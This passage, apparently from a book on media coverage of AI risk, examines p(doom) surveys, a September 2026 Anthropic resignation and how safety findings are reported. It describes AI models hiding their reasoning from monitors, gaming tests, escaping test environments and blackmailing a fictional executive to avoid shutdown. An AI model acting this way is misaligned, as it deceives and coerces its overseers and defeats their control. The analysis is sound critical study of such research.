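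Such a number can still be useful, because it is clearer than "a real possibility", which one reader might take as 2% and another as 40%, and because governments have to act on some guess about the future even if nobody states it. But the decimal place in a figure such as 16.2% comes from arithmetic on people's guesses and doesn't mean that anyone has measured the danger that precisely.

People are also bad at expressing small probabilities. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which answers criticism of the research group's own surveys, describes a 2023 experiment that gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people given a different prompt. AI Impacts replies that, as far as it knows, this result has appeared only once, and that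 someone who meant a tiny chance would probably write 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a fair defence of the median answer, but the experiment is still a good reason not to treat anyone's figure as exact.

### One survey, several headlines

For its 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues. It received 2,778 responses, a rate of about 15%. In one question, it asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Kauk, 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5%, a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers between 0% and 70%. Across the survey's questions about outcomes as bad as extinction, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance.

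A newspaper could accurately print any of these:

| Headline | What it reports |
|---|---|
| "AI researchers put risk of catastrophe at 5%" | Median |
| "AI researchers put risk of catastrophe at 16%" | Mean |
| "Up to half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk" | Share above a threshold, on the question with the highest result |
| "Some AI researchers put risk at 70% or more" | Top of the range |
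| "Some AI researchers see no risk at all" | Bottom of the range |

Ten invented answers show how the median, the mean and the share above a threshold can differ: 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 76%. The median is 5%, the mean is 16%, and four in ten people say at least 10%. If the most worried person answered 26% instead of 76%, the mean would fall to 11%, but the median and the share would stay the same. Changing "at least 10%" to "more than 10%" would reduce the share to three in ten. Field makes this mistake when he describes the AI Impacts result, and it matters because 10% is a round number that many people choose.

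The wording of the question matters as well. AI Impacts randomly gave some respondents a version about humans being unable to control advanced AI, and others a version limited to the next 100 years. The median answer to the loss-of-control version was 10%, twice the median for the general question. Taken literally, these medians are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause the catastrophe. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the result shows how much an answer can depend on what the question brings to mind.

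The choice of respondents may matter even more. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put almost the same question to people who had come to a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median answer of the 89 people they analysed was in the 40–60% range. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the figure, but people who choose to attend such a talk are not typical.

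Critics have raised a similar worry about AI Impacts. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the survey alongside effective altruism, a movement increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. With a 15% response rate, the half of respondents who answered 5% or more could represent as little as 7.5% of the people contacted. AI Impacts argues that this kind of bias is unlikely to explain the result, because the invitation didn't mention risk, about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and people who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

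The last point is good evidence that committed activists did not produce the 5%. It also means that many of the "expert" answers came from people who said they had barely considered the subject. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures.

Newer surveys have not settled the matter. A 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues was 53% larger but had a response rate of only 4%, according to AI Impacts. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could hold that policy view while giving extinction a very low probability, for example because they were worried about jobs or fraud.

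### What to print beside the number

A p(doom) estimate needs a time horizon. If the danger stayed the same from one decade to the next, a 10% risk per decade would come to about 65% over a century (1 − 0.9¹⁰), while a 10% risk over a century would be about 1% per decade. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026), a Fox Business story about Evan Hubinger's estimate, included "within next decade" in its headline, which shows that a headline has room for the time horizon.

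A story that quotes a probability should also give the outcome it refers to and any conditions on it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, giving a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That wording could include disasters that most people survive. The same document cites the finding that 38% of surveyed researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if someone builds AI that can outperform humans at every task. A person who gives a 10% chance on that condition, and a 50% chance that anyone builds such AI, puts the overall risk by that route at 5%.

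Readers also need the forecaster's reasons, and some idea of what other experts think. Quoting only the extremes, LeCun and Yampolskiy, would give a misleading picture. A list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20% and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 46%, and a survey median is a useful addition to any such list. All of this fits into a short paragraph, such as this invented one:

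> Dr Rivera, who tests AI agents at an independent laboratory, sees a 15% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI by 2050 if governments do not restrict its development. She expects companies to let agents run most of their computer networks by then, and in her tests the agents hid their mistakes in one run out of 12. Other experts' estimates vary widely. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question with no time limit was 5%, but one in 20 said 70% or more.

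A reader still can't check the 15% figure, but they can ask whether companies are really handing over their networks and whether agents hide their mistakes more or less often in the next round of tests.

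## How a warning becomes a news event: the statements of 2023 and the resignation of September 2026

A reporter can publish a warning about AI within an hour of receiving it. Confirming that a well-known researcher wrote it takes a few minutes, and the story is then accurate whether or not the researcher is right. A long system card takes longer to cover, because the reporter has to read it, find someone who can explain it, and convince an editor that a table of test results is news.

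Media researchers call the qualities that lead editors to pick a story "news values". Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge proposed a list of 12 in 1965, and a warning from a prominent AI researcher has many of them. It is negative and easy to understand, it involves an important person, and it happens on a particular day. If somebody equally important disagrees, editors have a conflict to report the next day. A slow rise in how often AI models cheat on tests has almost none of these qualities until somebody announces it.

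Warnings also seem to attract readers. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology coverage, collected examples in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. A Guardian writer reported that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios, and an essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared. These examples may not be typical, since writers are more likely to mention articles that were widely read.

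### Two texts from 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories argued that the laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators could not understand or reliably control. The letter cited about a dozen works in its footnotes, including Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues about the harms of language models.

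Reuters put the letter's most famous signatory in its headline, "Elon Musk and others urge AI pause", and focused on the demand and the people making it. Two days later, it reported that four experts cited in the footnotes had concerns about the letter. Reporters had followed up the citations quickly, but they produced another story about a dispute, because experts disowning a campaign are more newsworthy than the contents of their papers.

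The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, took the opposite approach in May, publishing a single 22-word sentence with no argument or footnotes. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told The New York Times that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. They would probably have disagreed about a much longer one.

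The statement is almost entirely a quoted warning, since its only support is the list of names. The Times led with those names ("A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn"). The BBC added scenarios from the centre's website, such as someone using drug-discovery tools to make chemical weapons, and quoted the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who thought current AI was far too weak for such dangers to materialise. The BBC's story therefore contained more technical content than the statement itself. Reuters' first story on the letter had left out some of the letter's technical content.

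### The resignation, day by day

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on the evening of Tuesday 8 September 2026. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, he had arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal before posting. In *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a personal technology blog, paddo (2026) relays sceptics' finding that the Journal published 18 minutes before the thread appeared.

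Evan Hubinger agreed with him within hours, as did Hubinger's Anthropic colleagues Samuel Marks and Joe Benton. By early Wednesday 9 September, The Next Web had published Hubinger's estimate of above 10% within a decade and his admission that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

The Associated Press (AP) supplies stories to many other outlets, so what it includes matters more than usual. Its first version, which ran that afternoon as MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), did not mention Hubinger. A fuller version the next morning, Huamani's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), reported that two current Anthropic employees had agreed with Coxon, but did not name them, give an estimate or mention the missing plan. Fortune ran this version under a headline about what Coxon saw "in 3 years of working at the lab",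 although he had spent only four months of that time at Anthropic and the rest at another company.

Two other reports from Wednesday gave more detail. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, named Hubinger and quoted Marks at length. Marks wrote that more senior employees were more worried, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) was an interview with Coxon about his work and his reasons for leaving.

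| Report | Hubinger's estimate and the missing plan | AI models breaking out of tests | Whether Coxon saw Anthropic compromise safety | His time at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPR News (AP), 9 September | No | Yes | No | No |
| Nolan, 9 September | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Axios interview, 9 September | No | In passing | Yes | Yes |
| Huamani (AP), 10 September | No | Yes | No | No |

Each of these stories left out something important. The AP's versions reported the break-outs, which are evidence, but not that the company's head of alignment science had backed the warning. Nolan reported his endorsement but not how short Coxon's time at Anthropic had been.

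Nolan also compared Hubinger's estimate with AI Impacts' 2022 survey of researchers, in which the median answer was a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI, and called the two figures close. But the survey question had no deadline and included severe disempowerment, while Hubinger was talking about everyone dying within ten years, so his estimate was much more pessimistic than the survey's despite the similar numbers.

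By Thursday the coverage was partly about who else agreed with the warning. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano now saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Semafor presented this as a change of mind, because he had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and be made safe. But Christiano had already put the risk of a catastrophe at 46%, so the news was mainly that he thought it might come soon. He was also about to join OpenAI's non-profit safety team.

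Explainers began appearing the same day. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon hadn't told people what to do. Coxon's sixth post did suggest a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, but ordinary readers can't impose one.

On Saturday 12 September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. Altman and Musk supported the idea of a slowdown. On Sunday, by paddo's account, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting the training of new models, while Coxon thought a halt might be necessary.

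Amodei's essay contained a forecast that readers may be able to check. He feared that without the necessary guardrails, a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027). But if this doesn't happen, he can reasonably say that the guardrails prevented it.

President Trump turned the story into a political fight. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that on Monday 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026) counts this as his third attack on AI safety rules in three days. He gave no technical reason for dismissing the danger. His remark is a quoted reassurance under the coding scheme described earlier.

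Reporters could check only one of his claims, that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI. Scribner's story included a comment made the same day by a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, who criticised the calls to slow down as fear-mongering.

The industry was divided too. Microsoft published a code of conduct for keeping humans in control of AI. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a call from Trump on stage at a technology conference and agreed with him that there was too much alarm. Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) reported that Trump told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". The news stories could usefully have mentioned, alongside Huang's opinion, that a slowdown would leave Nvidia with unsold chips.

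More careful assessments came later and from less famous people. For *UW researchers respond to recent concerns over AI risk* (2026), UW News interviewed five University of Washington academics on 16 September. One of them, Noah Smith, said the public knew too little about the "cage" the AI agents had escaped, meaning the permissions, tools and safeguards in the tests. He wanted those details before drawing conclusions about the wider risk. The interview involved no conflict or celebrities, and it came eight days after Coxon's posts.

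### How many people saw the warning

In its first story, the AP reported an audience of more than 100 million people overnight. Axios reported 115 million views on Wednesday, Forlini reported 150 million views on Thursday, and paddo reported 169 million views by Sunday morning. The AP's figure was almost certainly for views too. X can count repeat views by the same person, so the number of people who saw the post was smaller, perhaps much smaller.

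*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contains a similar mistake, referring to more than 100 million "accounts". Its comparison with earlier resignations is still useful because it uses views throughout. Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million.

The gap looks smaller when measured by reposts. By paddo's figures, people had reposted Coxon's first post 164,000 times, or about once per 1,000 views. Sharma's got about 5,000 reposts in its first 48 hours, or five per 1,000 views. Coxon therefore had about 169 times as many views as Sharma but only 33 times as many reposts. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but it suggests that X showed Coxon's post to many people who did nothing with it.

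Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's warning spread so far because of its timing. By September, large majorities of Americans opposed having a data centre built near them, and many were ready to hear bad news about AI. He also cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on availability cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. paddo credits the replies, because the companies had stayed silent after earlier resignations and this time senior staff agreed in public. All of these may have contributed, and one event isn't enough to tell how much each mattered. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the audience figures aren't evidence of whether Coxon was right.

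### What Coxon saw and what he fears

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. He was therefore well placed to say how fast models were improving and what his colleagues thought, but he did not lead safety research. His statements are of several kinds:

| Coxon's statement | What it is |
|---|---|
| Models know when researchers are testing them, which is "just a daily fact" of working with them | First-hand report |
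| Executives and senior researchers express fear in private and tone it down for the press | First-hand report |
| He has not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors | First-hand report |
| Companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners" | Expert judgement |
| AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" | Expert judgement |
| The people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | First-hand report of other people's judgement |

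The third row, from his interview with Axios, is probably the most useful thing he told reporters, and it did not fit the story most of them were telling. He had not watched Anthropic skip safety checks, though many readers would assume he had because he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. The accusation is compatible with what he told Axios if he thinks that racing to build superintelligence is irresponsible however carefully a company does it, but then he is judging the company's strategy, not reporting misconduct.

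Coxon's most quoted line, about killing everyone by the end of the decade, is easy to misread because he was reporting what others believed. *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reproduces the post, in which he went on to describe hearing their fears in private. The line is well supported as a report of beliefs at the companies, because Hubinger, Marks and Benton confirmed it under their own names. It is much weaker evidence that AI will kill anyone, since they may all have formed the fear from the same arguments and internal tests.

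### Two dozen insiders without names

On 24 November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed that their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Mills attributed this to "more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates". Coxon was only one person, but anyone could look up Coxon's name and career, whereas readers know almost nothing about Mills's sources.

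Reporters have good reasons to withhold names. Employees who describe secret models may lose their jobs or face a lawsuit, and without anonymity the public might hear nothing. A reporter who speaks to two dozen people can also compare their accounts and discard the ones that don't fit, which makes it unlikely that the dispute inside the companies is invented or just one person's grievance.

It doesn't show how widespread the fear is. The word "many" is used without a total, and both companies are large enough that two dozen sources could be a small minority even if all of them were employees. Some of the debate Mills describes also took place among people outside the companies. A July open letter asking for tools to slow AI development deliberately is better evidence of how widespread the concern is, since Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed it. But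 someone can want such tools without believing that today's models are too dangerous to release.

A person can also be familiar with a debate without having seen a test. Suppose one team finds that a model hides its reasoning, and writes a memo that 20 colleagues read. A reporter could find 20 people who honestly describe the result, even though there was only one experiment. Goldman's point about the guru and his followers applies here, but readers can't apply it without knowing who learned what from whom. Mills could have helped without naming anyone, for example by stating how many of the sources had run the tests or read the logs.

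The article does contain technical content. Mills explains that developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, which can also teach a model to cheat if cheating raises its score. She also explains that researchers watch for bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, and reports that the most advanced models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version of it. These claims about what happened in tests would be important if true, but the article gives no rates, describes no tests and cites no document, so outsiders can't tell how often a model did this. The unnamed researcher whom Mills quotes directly predicts that AI systems smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

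The companies' replies are modest evidence that the debate exists and hardly any evidence that the models can't be controlled. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Axios that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that keeping a model inside the company didn't make it safe. As Mills reports them, neither reply disputes that staff are worried, and a company that could strongly deny this would probably have done so.

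Other outlets repeated the story within hours, adding emotion but no new evidence. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) appeared about five hours after the original. It added comments by two Democratic members of Congress, several activists and "journalist Herb Scribner", who called the report a "pretty stark warning". Scribner had written Axios' September story about Trump's guardrails, so Raw Story may have presented an Axios reporter's promotion of Axios as an outside reaction. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026), from the celebrity news site TMZ, was more careful than the original in one respect, because it said that "some" employees thought the public should never get the models. Raw Story and TMZ both relied on the original report, but someone who saw all three headlines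 might think three newsrooms had confirmed the story.

### Did anyone offer evidence?

The technology journalist Karl Bode thinks the press embarrassed itself in September. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026), he writes that Coxon and others gave "zero evidence" that software was about to become "hyper-sentient" and kill everyone, and that journalists repeated the claim anyway.

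Bode is right about Coxon's forecast. Nothing in the thread measures the danger of extinction by 2030, and reporters who presented Coxon as a whistleblower rarely explained what he had disclosed. But Bode also attacks a claim about sentience that Coxon didn't make in the posts quoted here. Coxon wrote about systems that can hack and acquire power, which doesn't require sentience. His remark that models know when they are being tested comes closest to such a claim, but it concerns something researchers can observe in a model's behaviour.

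"Zero evidence" is also wrong about the coverage as a whole. The AP's first story described models from two companies breaking out of test environments and getting into real computer systems without permission. Bode himself attributes Coxon's resignation partly to these hacks. They are evidence that oversight can fail, which is one step in the argument for existential risk, but they are far from proving the rest.

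Hubinger also said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Unlike his estimate, this is a first-hand report, because he leads the team that would be expected to write that plan. If he were wrong, Anthropic could easily have corrected him by describing the plan. Reporters would be foolish to ignore his statement, even though it isn't evidence that a disaster is coming.

Coxon's short time at Anthropic, which Bode also holds against him, is a fair reason to doubt his account of how the company works, but it doesn't apply to Hubinger or Marks. Coxon's praise for Trump as a dealmaker, which Bode cites as a sign that Coxon may be unreliable, has very little to do with whether models recognise tests.

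Sceptical coverage could still give readers facts about the danger. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objected on 9 September that the word "rogue" wrongly treats software as a person and suits clickbait headlines. He then described what the agents had done, including how some of them impersonated a website's administrator.

### Was television in a panic?

The charge of panic also came from the right. Fox News' *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (2026) accused the American networks of offering "forecasts, not facts". Its best example is Savannah Guthrie opening NBC's *Today* programme on 14 September with the words "Doomsday warning!"

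However, according to the column itself, Guthrie's guest, the journalist Josh Tyrangiel, gave a fact as well as a warning. He said that people should be extremely worried, then described how AI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July. The column's other main example, ABC's *World News Tonight* on 15 September, opened with Trump rejecting the warnings. Two broadcasts picked by a critic can't show what the networks did over a whole week, and Bode reports that Fox News itself had Coxon on the air.

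Fox missed a clearer fault in ABC's report. As the column quotes him, the anchor David Muir attributed the estimate of more than 10% to "a former AI researcher". The estimate came from Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic. Muir or his scriptwriter had confused him with Coxon. The mistake left out the most newsworthy fact about the estimate, that a current employee had made it in public about his own field of work.

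### Are the warnings marketing?

Bode and many others suspect that companies talk about doom because it makes their products sound powerful. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington wondered whether OpenAI had announced its agents' hacks to appear as frightening as Anthropic. Chirag Shah, also at the university, partly agreed with critics who think the companies use such scares to distract people from present harms. He also considered the security threats real and saw no contradiction between the two views.

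The suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic had a large financial interest in its reputation that month because, according to Nolan, it was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value, because he left two months before any of his shares vested (became his to keep). But he still had a financial interest in the industry, since he owned shares in OpenAI.

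A useful way to judge whether a warning is marketing is to ask whether the speaker's company would have paid to publish it. A company could use "Our technology is so powerful that it frightens us" in an advertisement. It would be much less likely to advertise that "We do not yet have a plan" for controlling the technology, especially just before a share sale, when lawyers worry about everything employees write. Coxon also claimed that executives make their fears sound milder in public than in private, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings were marketing. Reporters could investigate that claim by asking other former staff.

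Trump unintentionally made an argument against the marketing theory by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If regulation would do that, the executives who ask for it have a strong reason not to exaggerate the danger. Bode assumes instead that new laws would protect the big companies from competition. Who is right depends on what the laws contain. A rule that only a rich company can afford to follow favours Anthropic and OpenAI, while a ban on training more powerful models would hurt them most. Reporters can judge an executive's motives better by finding out which kind of law the executive supports than by listening to tone of voice.

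A self-interested warning can still be true, as when a company that sells burglar alarms warns about burglary. The speaker's motive is a reason to look for evidence from someone else, and it matters most when a story contains only the speaker's word.

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suspected that the September alarm was a coordinated campaign as well as a sales pitch. Basu reports that he and his fellow podcasters suggested it was a "psyop" linked to the election season. There was some coordination, because Coxon had dealt with the Journal in advance and other accounts shared his thread within minutes. Interconnects says he probably also told AI safety groups of his plans, but calls this normal practice and says it is unlikely that anyone expected the reaction. Companies launch products in the same way. A newspaper should still tell readers when a source arranged the timing of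 a story, because otherwise an exclusive can look like something reporters uncovered.

### Who pays for the warnings, and who pays for the reporting

In Freethink, Weiss-Blatt argues that journalists quote warnings of catastrophe without mentioning the two movements behind much of the advocacy. These are effective altruism, which tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, and the rationalist community that grew up around websites such as LessWrong. She says three rich men funded much of this advocacy: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who later went to prison for fraud. She wants reporters to ask who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it, and who pays for the person's work.

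Those are good questions for any campaign group. The Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021, and readers of a story about its lobbying should know that it isn't a small charity. Reporters have sometimes covered the subject, though. Reuters' first story on the 2023 letter, citing a European Union register, named the Musk Foundation as the institute's main funder, although the cryptocurrency gift was far larger than anything Musk had given.

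The questions are less useful for the events of September 2026. Anthropic paid Hubinger's salary, and it makes its money by building the technology he was warning about. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, who have all paid for warnings about advanced AI, also invested in Anthropic in its early years. Their investments could reflect self-interest, but they could also reflect a fear of AI and a wish for a cautious company to build it first.

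Weiss-Blatt also thinks that the movements' catastrophe scenarios are "riddled with holes", and that their promoters now care more about keeping up a shared story than about whether the claims are valid. Knowing who funds the movements can't settle whether she is right about the scenarios. The source of a laboratory test's funding is a reason to check its method, but it doesn't show whether the model disabled its monitoring. People who dismiss the danger also need to be asked about their financial interests, starting with anyone whose income depends on selling chips or AI products.

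Donors pay for some of the journalism too. The best-known example is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which trains reporters, pays for them to work in established newsrooms and publishes the news site Transformer. Its funders have included Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which distributes much of Moskovitz's money. Moody linked to Transformer's timeline of the agent incidents in his sceptical article.

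That link is a small argument for such funding. Somebody has to spend days establishing what an AI agent did and when, and a newsroom that depends on traffic has little reason to pay for that work. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Weiss-Blatt quotes, says that shallow or sensational technology stories take fewer resources and often attract more readers. A donor who pays for a reporter's time can make slower reporting possible, including investigations of AI companies that buy advertising or sign deals with publishers.

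The worry is that donors will get the coverage they want without asking for it or changing anyone's article. A funder who believes that AI may end the world will tend to support training programmes that take the idea seriously, and those programmes may choose applicants who already do. Some supporters of AI safety have treated scepticism about rapid progress as a failing that better-funded journalism would correct. Other supporters rightly criticised this view. A reporter can doubt that superhuman AI is near and still do excellent work on the failures of today's systems.

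AI companies create a similar problem when they fund news organisations. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to pay for Axios to open newsrooms in four American cities. Axios later published Mills' report, which was unflattering to OpenAI, so the money evidently didn't prevent tough coverage in that case. But one article can't rule out subtler effects, just as Transformer's timeline can't rule them out for Tarbell.

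Newsrooms can easily adopt some safeguards, such as disclosing the funding in the story itself, refusing to show drafts to funders, and taking grants from donors who disagree with one another. Researchers could also test the effect of funding directly with the coding scheme described earlier. They could take stories by grant-funded reporters and by their colleagues at the same newspapers, hide the bylines, and compare the shares of technical content and quoted warnings. If the grants improve reporting, the funded stories should contain more evidence, including evidence unwelcome to the donors.

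## How incidents and research findings are reported

A reporter can print a short warning whole, but not a test result. Researchers write the result up in a paper or company report, a press office summarises the report, a reporter summarises it again, and other outlets rewrite the reporter's story. This invented example shows how much can go missing even if nobody along the way writes anything false:

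| Stage | Wording | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Research report | "We told the agent to finish its task at any cost. It deleted its activity log in 12 of 200 runs. Without that instruction it did so in none of 200. We do not know how often this happens in ordinary use." | Nothing |
| Press release | "Under pressure to finish a task, the agent deleted its activity log in 6% of tests." | The number of runs, the comparison, the caveat |
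| First news story | "An AI agent deleted records of its own activity during safety tests, researchers found." | The instruction, the rate |
| Rewritten story | "AI caught wiping its tracks" | The fact that it was a test |

The number of runs matters because 12 in 200 and 3 in 50 are both 6%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 10% with 200 runs and from 2% to 16% with 50. The comparison shows that the behavior depended on the instruction, so a company could reduce the danger by not giving it. Without the rate, readers can't tell this agent from one that deletes its log every time.

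News stories can also put caveats where few people will read them. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, a checklist by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, describes a 2019 CNN story headlined "AI may be as effective as medical specialists at diagnosing disease". The study behind the story had found that fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices. At the end of the story, an expert called this the real message.

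### Exaggeration in press releases

Scientists often blame journalists for exaggeration, but much of it is already in the press release. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers they described and with 668 news stories about them. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration:

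| Exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it when the press release did | News stories that contained it when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice more direct than the paper's | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A stronger claim of cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

For cause and effect, the odds of an exaggerated news story were about 19 times as high when the press release exaggerated:

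(0.81 ÷ 0.19) ÷ (0.18 ÷ 0.82) ≈ 19

This doesn't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since press officers and reporters may be inclined to exaggerate the same findings. But the last column shows that most reporters who received a careful press release wrote a careful story, at least in these respects. Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerated press releases got more coverage.

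Research on AI has the same problem. In October 2026 the University of California, Berkeley announced a study under the headline "Using AI for just 10 minutes erodes your ability to persist at hard things". According to *Are scientists to blame for sensationalist science news?* (Cutts, 2026), people who did fractions and reading questions with AI for ten minutes and then lost access to it gave up sooner than people who had never had it. The test had no penalty for wrong answers. The biologist Carl Bergstrom compared this to taking away people's shovels halfway through digging a hole. Rachit Dubey, who co-authored the study, said the press had misrepresented it and that this wasn't the authors' fault. Bergstrom disagreed, because scientists can check their own university's press release, though not a newspaper's story. Cutts largely agrees with him about press releases, which she calls advertisements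 in the shape of news.

Unlike universities, AI companies often run safety tests on models they built themselves. They often also write the report and announce the result, so they can exaggerate or play down a danger at every stage before a journalist is involved.

### The blackmail experiments

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that during a test its new model, Claude Opus 4, had threatened to reveal an engineer's affair. A month later the company published *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which described similar tests of 16 models from several developers.

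The researchers gave each model control of an email account at a fictional company and the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. Emails in the account showed that an executive named Kyle was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The scenario left the model few ways to prevent the shutdown other than blackmail.

In 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's o3 did so much less often, at 12% and 9%, both in an adapted version of the scenario.

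The researchers also varied the scenario to find what triggered the behaviour. Either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans was enough to produce some harmful behaviour. In control versions with neither, the models did nothing harmful. The researchers wrote that they knew of no such case in real use. They also wrote that they had deliberately limited the models' options, and that putting so many important facts close together might have made blackmail unusually obvious.

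The 96% is hard to interpret because of another version of the experiment, in which the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. This could mean that tests understate the danger, because the model behaves better when it detects one. Its remarks about the situation could also be part of the same improvised story as the blackmail. In either case, the 96% is the rate in one scenario and doesn't predict how often Claude would blackmail people who tried to replace it.

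Two early news reports, TechCrunch's *Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline* and the BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, covered the May test. A third, TechCrunch's *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*, covered the larger study.

| | TechCrunch, May | BBC, May | TechCrunch, June |
|---|---|---|---|
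| Says the company was fictional | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Says the test left the model few other options | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a rate | Yes, 84% | No, only "often" | Yes, for several models |
| Says other developers' models did it too | No | Yes, from a researcher's post | Yes |
| Quotes a named researcher from outside Anthropic | No | No | No |

All three reports explained the artificial set-up, so the complaint that journalists hide it doesn't apply to them. But none of the headlines mentions a test, and people who saw only a headline could easily think that a model had blackmailed a real engineer.

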